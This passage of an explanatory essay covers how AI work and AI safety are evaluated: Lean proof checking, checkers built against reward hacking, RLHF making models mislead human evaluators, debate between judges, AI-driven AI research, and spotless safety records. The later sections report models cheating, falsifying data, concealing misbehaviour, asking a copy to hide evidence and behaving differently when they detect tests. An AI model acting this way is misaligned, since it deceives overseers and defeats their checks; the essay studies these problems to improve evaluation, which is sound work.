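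Tao and his co-authors responded by making the checkers stricter. They used exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed upper and lower limits on every number. They counted any remaining uncertainty against the proposed solution. Another problem was to find the largest sofa that can slide round a corner in a corridor. A checker that tests the sofa's position only at certain moments may miss it cutting through a wall in between. The team's checker counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, and AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best-known shape.

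Other users of the system reached a similar conclusion. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes the mathematician responsible for designing checkers "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Designing such a checker can take a lot of work, but a flawed one does less lasting damage here than on a coding benchmark. The answer is an object that anyone can save, so a researcher who later finds a flaw in the checker can run a stricter check on the same answer without running the system again.

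*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists further weaknesses. HorizonMath accepts some formulas because their value matches a known number to many digits, which is strong evidence but not proof. A system could pass by typing in the digits, so HorizonMath uses an AI judge to look for this. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its own set because their checkers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in the set may have no solution of the required kind, and no checker can give a system credit for discovering this.

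### Formal proof checking

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Checking a written proof can take experts months. A formal proof avoids this because the statement and every step are written in code that a program can check. The most widely used language for this is Lean. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and it works the same way whether a student or a superhuman system wrote the proof.

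A system could still try to cheat by altering a definition the statement relies on, inserting a placeholder where the proof should be, or switching off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to block these tricks. It keeps a trusted copy of the statement and requires the submission to prove exactly that statement, using the same definitions and only Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again on a separate, clean installation. An evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that isolates the submission.

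### Epoch's open Erdős problems

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs the website that lists the Erdős problems, used this method to build FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. He wanted problems interesting and difficult enough for a human solution to merit a paper in a leading journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

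Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first official run. Five models each got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The benchmark addresses each of the usual ways to get a misleadingly high score. The models had no internet access, and the latest training cutoff was June 2026, before anyone had published a solution. Comparator limited the opportunities for reward hacking. Epoch AI reported every attempt in the run, so readers can also see how often Astra failed. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that companies announcing solutions usually leave out the failure rate, the cost and the amount of human help.

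Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

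Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the official limit of $300, so the official score depended partly on the budget. All the attempts together, including the extra ones, cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

A verified proof is strong evidence that a system can solve a problem, but failing to produce one is weak evidence that it can't, because the system has to write the proof in Lean as well as find it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, the written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite.

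Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous open problem may also be easier than it looks, because a small adjustment of existing methods that everyone had missed may solve it. Lean cannot detect this, nor can it detect that a solution already exists in an obscure paper, which was the problem with OpenAI's Erdős claim of October 2025.

### The proved statement and the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person writing it in Lean forgets "greater than 2", a system can disprove it at once, because the smallest sum of two primes is 4. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, and the real conjecture would still be open.

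This happens in practice with subtler wording. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a proof-searching system worked through 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several possible meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

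For their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI acknowledged at launch that some might contain errors and was seeking further expert review. Reviewing a statement is usually far less work than reviewing a proof, and the evaluator can do it before any system attempts the problem.

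A formal proof can also differ from the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a false proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who treated that result as a check on the original argument would have been misled.

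Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much more important proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous problems with a prize of $1 million each, by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the closest Lean result requires five and so proves something weaker. A second estimate and the argument for it also differ between the paper and the Lean proof.

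The mismatch between the paper's proof and the Lean proof does not show that the result is false. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone judging whether the AI solved the problem can rely on the Lean proof if its final statement is the right one. But a mathematician who wants to build on a step in the paper needs to check that step separately.

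### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems.

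According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the first three within 24 hours, one because its proof had a sign error and two because they depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It said it found the errors in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

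The large number of attempts matters much more for the results without a Lean proof, because Lean would reject false proofs however many attempts the model had made. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model solves 200 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 3% of the other 3,800. That adds 114 false proofs, so 36% of the claimed solutions are wrong. The effect is the same as when a developer publishes the best of many test scores.

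Mathematicians who looked at the manuscripts had mixed opinions. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. According to a later Infobae article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to have serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, so that outsiders can compare its successes with its failures, as they can with Epoch's benchmark.

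A result can have a Lean proof before anyone understands it. One manuscript with a Lean proof claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many computing tasks. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the new proofs. An evaluator can still accept the result as real if the formal statement is right, but experts need much longer to judge whether it contains a new idea.

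### Later outside checks

Epoch's list of Erdős problems gives one outside view of OpenAI's release, because Bloom chose the problems before OpenAI published its manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, up from the five that Astra had solved at launch. OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. These results can't be compared with Astra's 3% score, because the new model worked under a different budget and conditions. But they are better evidence of broad ability than solutions to problems OpenAI had selected itself.

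On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the researchers who formulated the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. They stressed that their involvement does not certify the result. The Lean proof is public, so others can check it too.

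In another result, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. This is the first half of another million-dollar problem. OpenAI did not release the 1,147-page written proof, but asked five outside physicists to assess the result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

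It was sensible for the physicists to judge whether the formal statement was the right one and for the kernel to check an argument too long for them to follow. But OpenAI chose the physicists. The day before the announcement, a panel of mathematicians that advises AI companies had recommended against choosing in advance who sees a result first, partly because it lets a company benefit from the experts' reputations. The committee has since published the Lean version, so others can repeat its check. Even so, few people can judge the formal statement. Goldbach's conjecture can be stated formally in a line or two, but a formal version of the Yang–Mills problem has to define what it means for a quantum theory to exist, and only specialists can tell whether the definition is right.

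## Judging high-stakes work that nobody can readily check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying the factors settles whether a factorization is right, and running a proof checker settles whether a formal proof is valid. Much of the work that people hope to get from superhuman systems is harder to check. A national plan for cutting hospital deaths can run to hundreds of pages, and it may take years to learn whether it was right. Many people conclude that plausibility checks are weakest where mistakes do the most harm.

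### Whether checks weaken as stakes rise

High-stakes work can be hard to check. It is often long, and one bad step can ruin it. A reviewer who has time to read only a tenth of the steps, chosen at random, will miss a single fatal error nine times in ten. The work is often new as well, so there is no known answer to compare it with. The system may also know more than the people judging it.

Delay also has drawbacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one AI lab alone would only change which lab leads. Evaluators therefore face pressure to decide before they have finished checking.

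The stakes of a piece of work do not determine how hard it is to check. Some encryption is secure only because nobody can factor a certain large number. If an AI system produced the factors, the consequences could be grave, but one multiplication would confirm the answer. Similarly, a tester can confirm that a program breaks into widely used software by running it on an isolated copy. Conversely, low-stakes work can be hard to check.

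| Work | Stakes | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number that protects encrypted messages | High | Easy: multiply them |
| A program that breaks into widely used software | High | Easy: run it on an isolated copy |
| An answer to an open-ended AI research question | High | Hard: experts need days and may disagree |
| A finding that a system is safe to release | High | Hard: a fault may appear only in use |
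| A solved sudoku | Low | Easy: inspect the rows, columns and boxes |
| A comic poem | Low | Hard: readers disagree about what is funny |

So the general claim is false, but it is true of some of the most important decisions. Dangerous abilities are often easier to prove than safety, because a working break-in proves that a program has a weakness, but no single demonstration can rule out others.

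AI systems are also easier to train on work that a program can score. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that AI performance lags in areas that are hard to score automatically, such as creative writing and experimental design. A superhuman score on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how good the same system is at tasks that are hard to check.

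### How training on approval misleads evaluators

People have to judge work that no program can check. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who later evaluate the answers.

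Wen and colleagues used small models on two kinds of task with known answers. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers counted how often these evaluators accepted a wrong answer before and after the models' training.

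| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise wasn't due to less effort. The trained models had become better at presenting wrong answers. They invented more convincing evidence, gave more consistent arguments, and wrote tangled programs that passed an evaluator's few simple tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear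 layout made the error easier to find.

Suppose that half the programs are correct and that evaluators approve 80% of those. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved program is correct would then fall from about 73% before training to about 63% afterwards.

The models that Wen and colleagues tested were much weaker than current ones, and evaluators given more than ten minutes would probably do better. When the researchers trained models on correctness rather than human approval, the models misled people far less often. Evaluators should therefore ask what a system's training rewarded. If it rewarded the approval of people much like them, their own approval is weak evidence that the work is correct.

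Few organisations have much time for checking. An internal Anthropic study estimated that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input.

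### Using debate to help a weaker judge

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find an error alone can recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement.

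That gain is encouraging, but guessing would score 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put 57.6% only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The debate mostly undid mistaken beliefs, and judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. Groups of judges did better when their votes were weighted by confidence, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed results with model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from debate than the people did.

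Elasky and colleagues found a clearer benefit on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a judge that saw only the proposer's output. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

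The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique can replace a full debate with less work.

Evaluators can check both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers, but the problems that matter most have none. A critic that is good at finding bugs may be poor at finding flaws in a policy, and Elasky and colleagues treat the extension to such work as an untested hypothesis. If the critic is a copy of the proposer, it may also miss the same flaws.

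A single adviser can help a judge more than a debate does when the adviser is right, but can do more harm when it is wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this pattern with two AI models as judges of disputed claims about Covid and the climate. In high-stakes work, debate is usually the better choice because avoiding the greater harm matters more than the lost benefit.

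### When judges debate each other

In another kind of debate, several judges give verdicts, read each other's reasons and vote again. This is attractive when nobody trusts any one judge, but it can destroy useful information. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether programs were correct, first independently and then in three rounds of debate. The results below cover the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

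| Measure | Before debate | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict correct | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Wrong verdicts | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong and unanimous verdicts | 8 | 22 |

Almost all of the convergence came in the first round, and 96% of the judges who changed their verdicts moved towards the majority they had just seen. Good arguments explain little of the convergence. When Shu asked each judge to look again without seeing the others' verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much.

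Shu emphasises that split votes had flagged two thirds of the errors before the debate. That overstates the loss on these programs, because about 60% of all the votes were split. A split was only a weak warning, since the majority was wrong on about 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. Narrow splits were more informative. Among all 600 programs in the study, the majority was right on 65% of the 4–3 votes and 86% of the others. The 291 programs include few narrow splits, because one judge often gave unreadable answers on contested programs and Shu had to drop those programs.

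An evaluator should therefore record the judges' independent votes before any discussion and spend the limited checking time on the programs where the vote was closest. Shu tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running some of the program's tests. Before the debate, this could correct the verdict on two programs. Afterwards, it changed nothing, because no vote was close enough for one judge to change the outcome. As with the ten unanimous witnesses in the police line-up, agreement is weak evidence when a single cause could have produced all of it.

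### AI research as the main case

Research on AI itself is high-stakes because systems that improve their successors could speed up AI development. It is also hard to judge. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme acceleration or to rule one out in advance. It adds that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

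*When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so evidence has to come from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published such evidence, an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

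Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the system under study was in effect helping to grade itself. A constant bias cannot explain the whole rise, because a rater that overrated a lot of simple work would have done so in February too. But by August, more of the work was probably near the boundary between collaborating and leading, where generous rating has the most effect. If a fifth of all the work was on that boundary and the models always rated it as led by Claude, the true share Claude led would be 6%.

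An independent team could test this by rating only 200 randomly chosen tasks. If it put 26% of them at AL4, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

The index also measures only who does the work, not its quality. To measure quality, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, each with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the reviewers were well placed to judge the work because they had spent months on the same questions.

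The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents discarded promising ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the failures as findings. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same problems.

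Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so a transcript audit would have found nothing wrong, even though the work was not worth publishing. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but buried them among minor complaints. The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft, but this doesn't show that it could tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejects everything would have had the same record.

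The study covers only two questions, and its authors knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Blind peer review avoids those biases but has worse problems here. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

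Agents have done much better on research with a fixed scoring rule. In an Anthropic experiment summarised by Winsome Marketing, two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one, and Claude agents closed 97%. The agents' findings did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This result and the rejected papers could both accurately reflect what AI systems could do in 2026, because an agent can measure its progress on a scored problem but not on an open question.

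### Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of the overall effect. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties, and attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI.

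METR's evidence is better than Anthropic's own index because METR had access to staff and unpublished results. But its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions, citing commercial confidentiality, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual.

Staff estimates were far higher. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. A person can write code 12 times faster while the project advances only a little faster, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and check the results.

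### Reading an ambiguous score in two ways

Even after all these checks, a result may still have a wide range of plausible interpretations. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. A sensible rule is to use the high end of the range when judging whether the system is dangerous, and the low end when judging whether to rely on it.

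This may seem inconsistent, but it follows from the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the system has the ability in question. A precaution that costs C and prevents a harm H is worthwhile if

p > C ÷ H

Relying on the system gains B if it has the ability and loses L if it does not, so relying on it is worthwhile if

p > L ÷ (B + L)

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the system has a certain ability. The precaution is worth taking if the probability that the system has the ability is above 1%. Suppose also that relying on the system would gain $5 million if it has the ability and lose $95 million if it doesn't. Relying on it is worthwhile only if that probability is above 95%. An evaluator who puts the probability at 30% should take the precaution but not rely on the system, because the two decisions require different levels of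 confidence.

If an evaluator can narrow p only to between 5% and 60%, the decisions do not change. The rule matters when the range crosses a threshold. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards once AI doubles its pace of development. METR's central estimate of 1.9 falls just short, but its range extends to 3, so the company should start preparing the safeguards. A manager who wants to cut next year's research staff, believing AI has doubled their output, should plan on 1.3, the low end of the range.

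Under the same rule, an evaluator asking whether a system is dangerous should look mainly for reasons the score might be too low, such as a poor harness or too small a budget, while one asking whether the system can be relied on should look mainly for reasons it might be too high, such as leaked test data, loopholes and lenient judges.

### The cost of false alarms

An evaluator who always assumes the worst will raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 systems have ambiguous scores and one of them would cause $1 billion of harm if released. If each postponed release costs $100 million, postponing all 20 costs $2 billion, twice the harm prevented.

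The rule works better if a high reading leads first to a further test, which is cheaper than postponement. Suppose the test costs $5 million per system and flags the dangerous system along with three harmless ones. Testing all 20 costs $100 million and postponing the four it flags costs $400 million, for a total of $500 million. If the test missed the dangerous system one time in five, the expected total would rise to about $680 million, which is still less than the harm. If no further test is possible, the decision depends on whether the harm is large enough to justify postponing all 20.

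False alarms also use up attention. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. If a looser definition of danger doubled the flags, people could still read only about 50, so the extra flags would help only if the automated review ranked them well.

The high end of the range should also be limited to the highest value consistent with the other evidence, because someone can always imagine a more alarming reading. METR did not treat Sol as a system with a 270-hour horizon, because the trend and Sol's other scores gave no sign of one. The evaluator should choose the limit before seeing the result, for the same reason as with the honest chance in Bayes' rule.

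Reading low can also do harm, since people may refuse to use a system that would have helped them. The system should be compared with what they would otherwise do, not with perfection. If doctors miss 10% of a certain cancer and a program misses between 4% and 9%, the program does better even on the low reading. If the program's range is 4% to 15%, a hospital could have it check only the scans that doctors have already cleared, so that it could catch missed cancers but not overrule a doctor who had found one.

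Developers have an incentive to apply the rule backwards, since customers and investors reward high estimates of ability and regulators may respond to high estimates of danger. A news item on the trading platform Webull reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the overall risk from automated research as low. Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, though it was less confident than before because its tests had begun to saturate. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that the company later told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

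Those statements are compatible. The filing also warns that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk. But a reader can reasonably ask a company to give investors and safety evaluators the same range for the same quantity, and to explain which end of that range it uses for each decision.

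## Judging a system whose safety record looks spotless

The checks so far help an evaluator judge what a system can do. Anyone who plans to give it access to money, private files or other people's computers also needs to know how it will behave. The usual evidence is its record in tests and past work. A record free of misconduct, such as cheating, deceiving users or exceeding permissions, is the most reassuring, but it can come from a system that has learned what testers look for as well as from one that behaves well.

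### The Lance Armstrong problem

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named the difficulty of judging a spotless safety record after the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean, while officials disqualified many of his rivals for taking drugs. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used drugs over the course of his career and had led a sophisticated doping programme.

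Karnofsky imagines developers who notice that their AI systems sometimes deceive people. They change the training and then find fewer deceptions. He gives three possible explanations, which can also be combined:

- The systems have become more honest.
- The systems have become better at deceiving, so people notice less of it.
- The systems have become better at judging when someone would catch them, and deceive only when nobody would.

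Training can produce a misleading record even if the system isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and monitors can recognise 8 of those cases. If training removes all 8, the recorded rate falls from 8 in 1,000 to zero, but the true rate falls from 10 in 1,000 to 2.

*Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of the essay, gives one reason deception is hard to train away. A system can often achieve its goals better by deceiving the people in charge, and because this is true, a capable system may discover it. Developers could try to make it untrue, keep the system from noticing it, or stop the system from acting on it. The response argues that making it untrue is as hard as aligning AI with human intentions, and that keeping a system ignorant of one truth is unlikely to work because truths are connected.

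Karnofsky's argument shows that a fall in observed misconduct does not prove that conduct has improved. It doesn't show that any particular system is hiding something, or that concealment is likely. To judge either, an evaluator needs some idea of how common concealment is and how often monitors miss it.

### Strong performance is no evidence of loyalty

When a junior trader suddenly outperforms everyone else at a bank, the bank has a reason to audit the accounts, because honest traders rarely do that well. Developers build each AI system to outperform the last one, so a sudden jump in performance gives nobody a particular reason to check the system's conduct.

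*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) described a simulated company network with strong defences, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI investigated and found that a mistake in the network's set-up had given the successful models a better starting position than it intended. This affects how skilled the models appear, but neither the break-ins nor the mistake shows whether they would stay within their permissions in real work.

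If a loyal system and a disloyal one are equally skilled, they are equally likely to succeed. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule, success leaves the odds of disloyalty unchanged.

Success can also lead a company to check less. Suppose a system breaks its rules in 5 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers recognise every breach they look at. If they check a random 10% of the work, they have a 41% chance of catching at least one breach. If good results persuade the company to check only 1%, the chance falls to 5%. The company will then probably see a clean record, which may seem to justify the lighter checking.

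### Whether a clean record can be more worrying than a bad one

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating upset METR's time-horizon measurement in June 2026, and METR noted that the model also sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR still called this "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues dangerous aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults, the monitoring would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

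METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had some grounds for this, since in one reported incident the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

If finding misconduct would raise an evaluator's concern about a model, then by the rules of probability, finding none has to lower it. The two results therefore can't both count against the model, although suspicion of a spotless record seems to imply that they do and that no record could reassure anyone.

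An invented example shows how METR's reasoning can avoid the contradiction. Suppose that 70% of systems are honest, 20% misbehave openly and 10% conceal their misconduct. Honest systems get a clean record only 90% of the time, because testers sometimes mistake an accident for misconduct. Systems that misbehave openly get a clean record 5% of the time, and those that conceal their misconduct always do.

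| Kind of system | Before testing | After a clean record | After a record with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 85% | 27% |
| Misbehaves openly | 20% | 1% | 73% |
| Conceals misconduct | 10% | 14% | 0% |

A clean record nearly rules out open misbehaviour, which makes both honesty and concealment more likely. Suppose an open misbehaver does 1 unit of harm and a concealer does 10. The expected harm is 1.2 units before testing, 1.4 after a clean record and 0.7 after a record with misconduct. An evaluator can therefore worry more about a system with a clean record while also thinking it more likely to be honest. Not every outcome is bad news, since a record with misconduct lowers the expected harm in this example.

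The conclusion depends on how often testers catch concealers. If they catch half, a clean record lowers the expected harm to about 0.7. METR says traditional testing before release can't show whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, because finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Without such access, an evaluator can't tell which version of the example applies.

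### Evaluation awareness

Karnofsky also discusses Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. An AI model may likewise behave differently when it recognises a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that a user needed. Across 26 tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it was aware of a test and more if it was unaware. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

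The difficulty had grown by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes Apollo's finding that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of runs at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the first setting. Given this awareness and its own three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

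These rates cover only the awareness that a model writes down, so the true rates may be higher. In the system card, OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to contaminated tests. A model that works out what a behaviour test measures effectively knows which answers will pass.

The problem extends beyond American companies. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated.

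A small experiment from November 2026 suggests how much a model's awareness of being tested can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with a planted shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. That line cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and used a single environment, very tentative.

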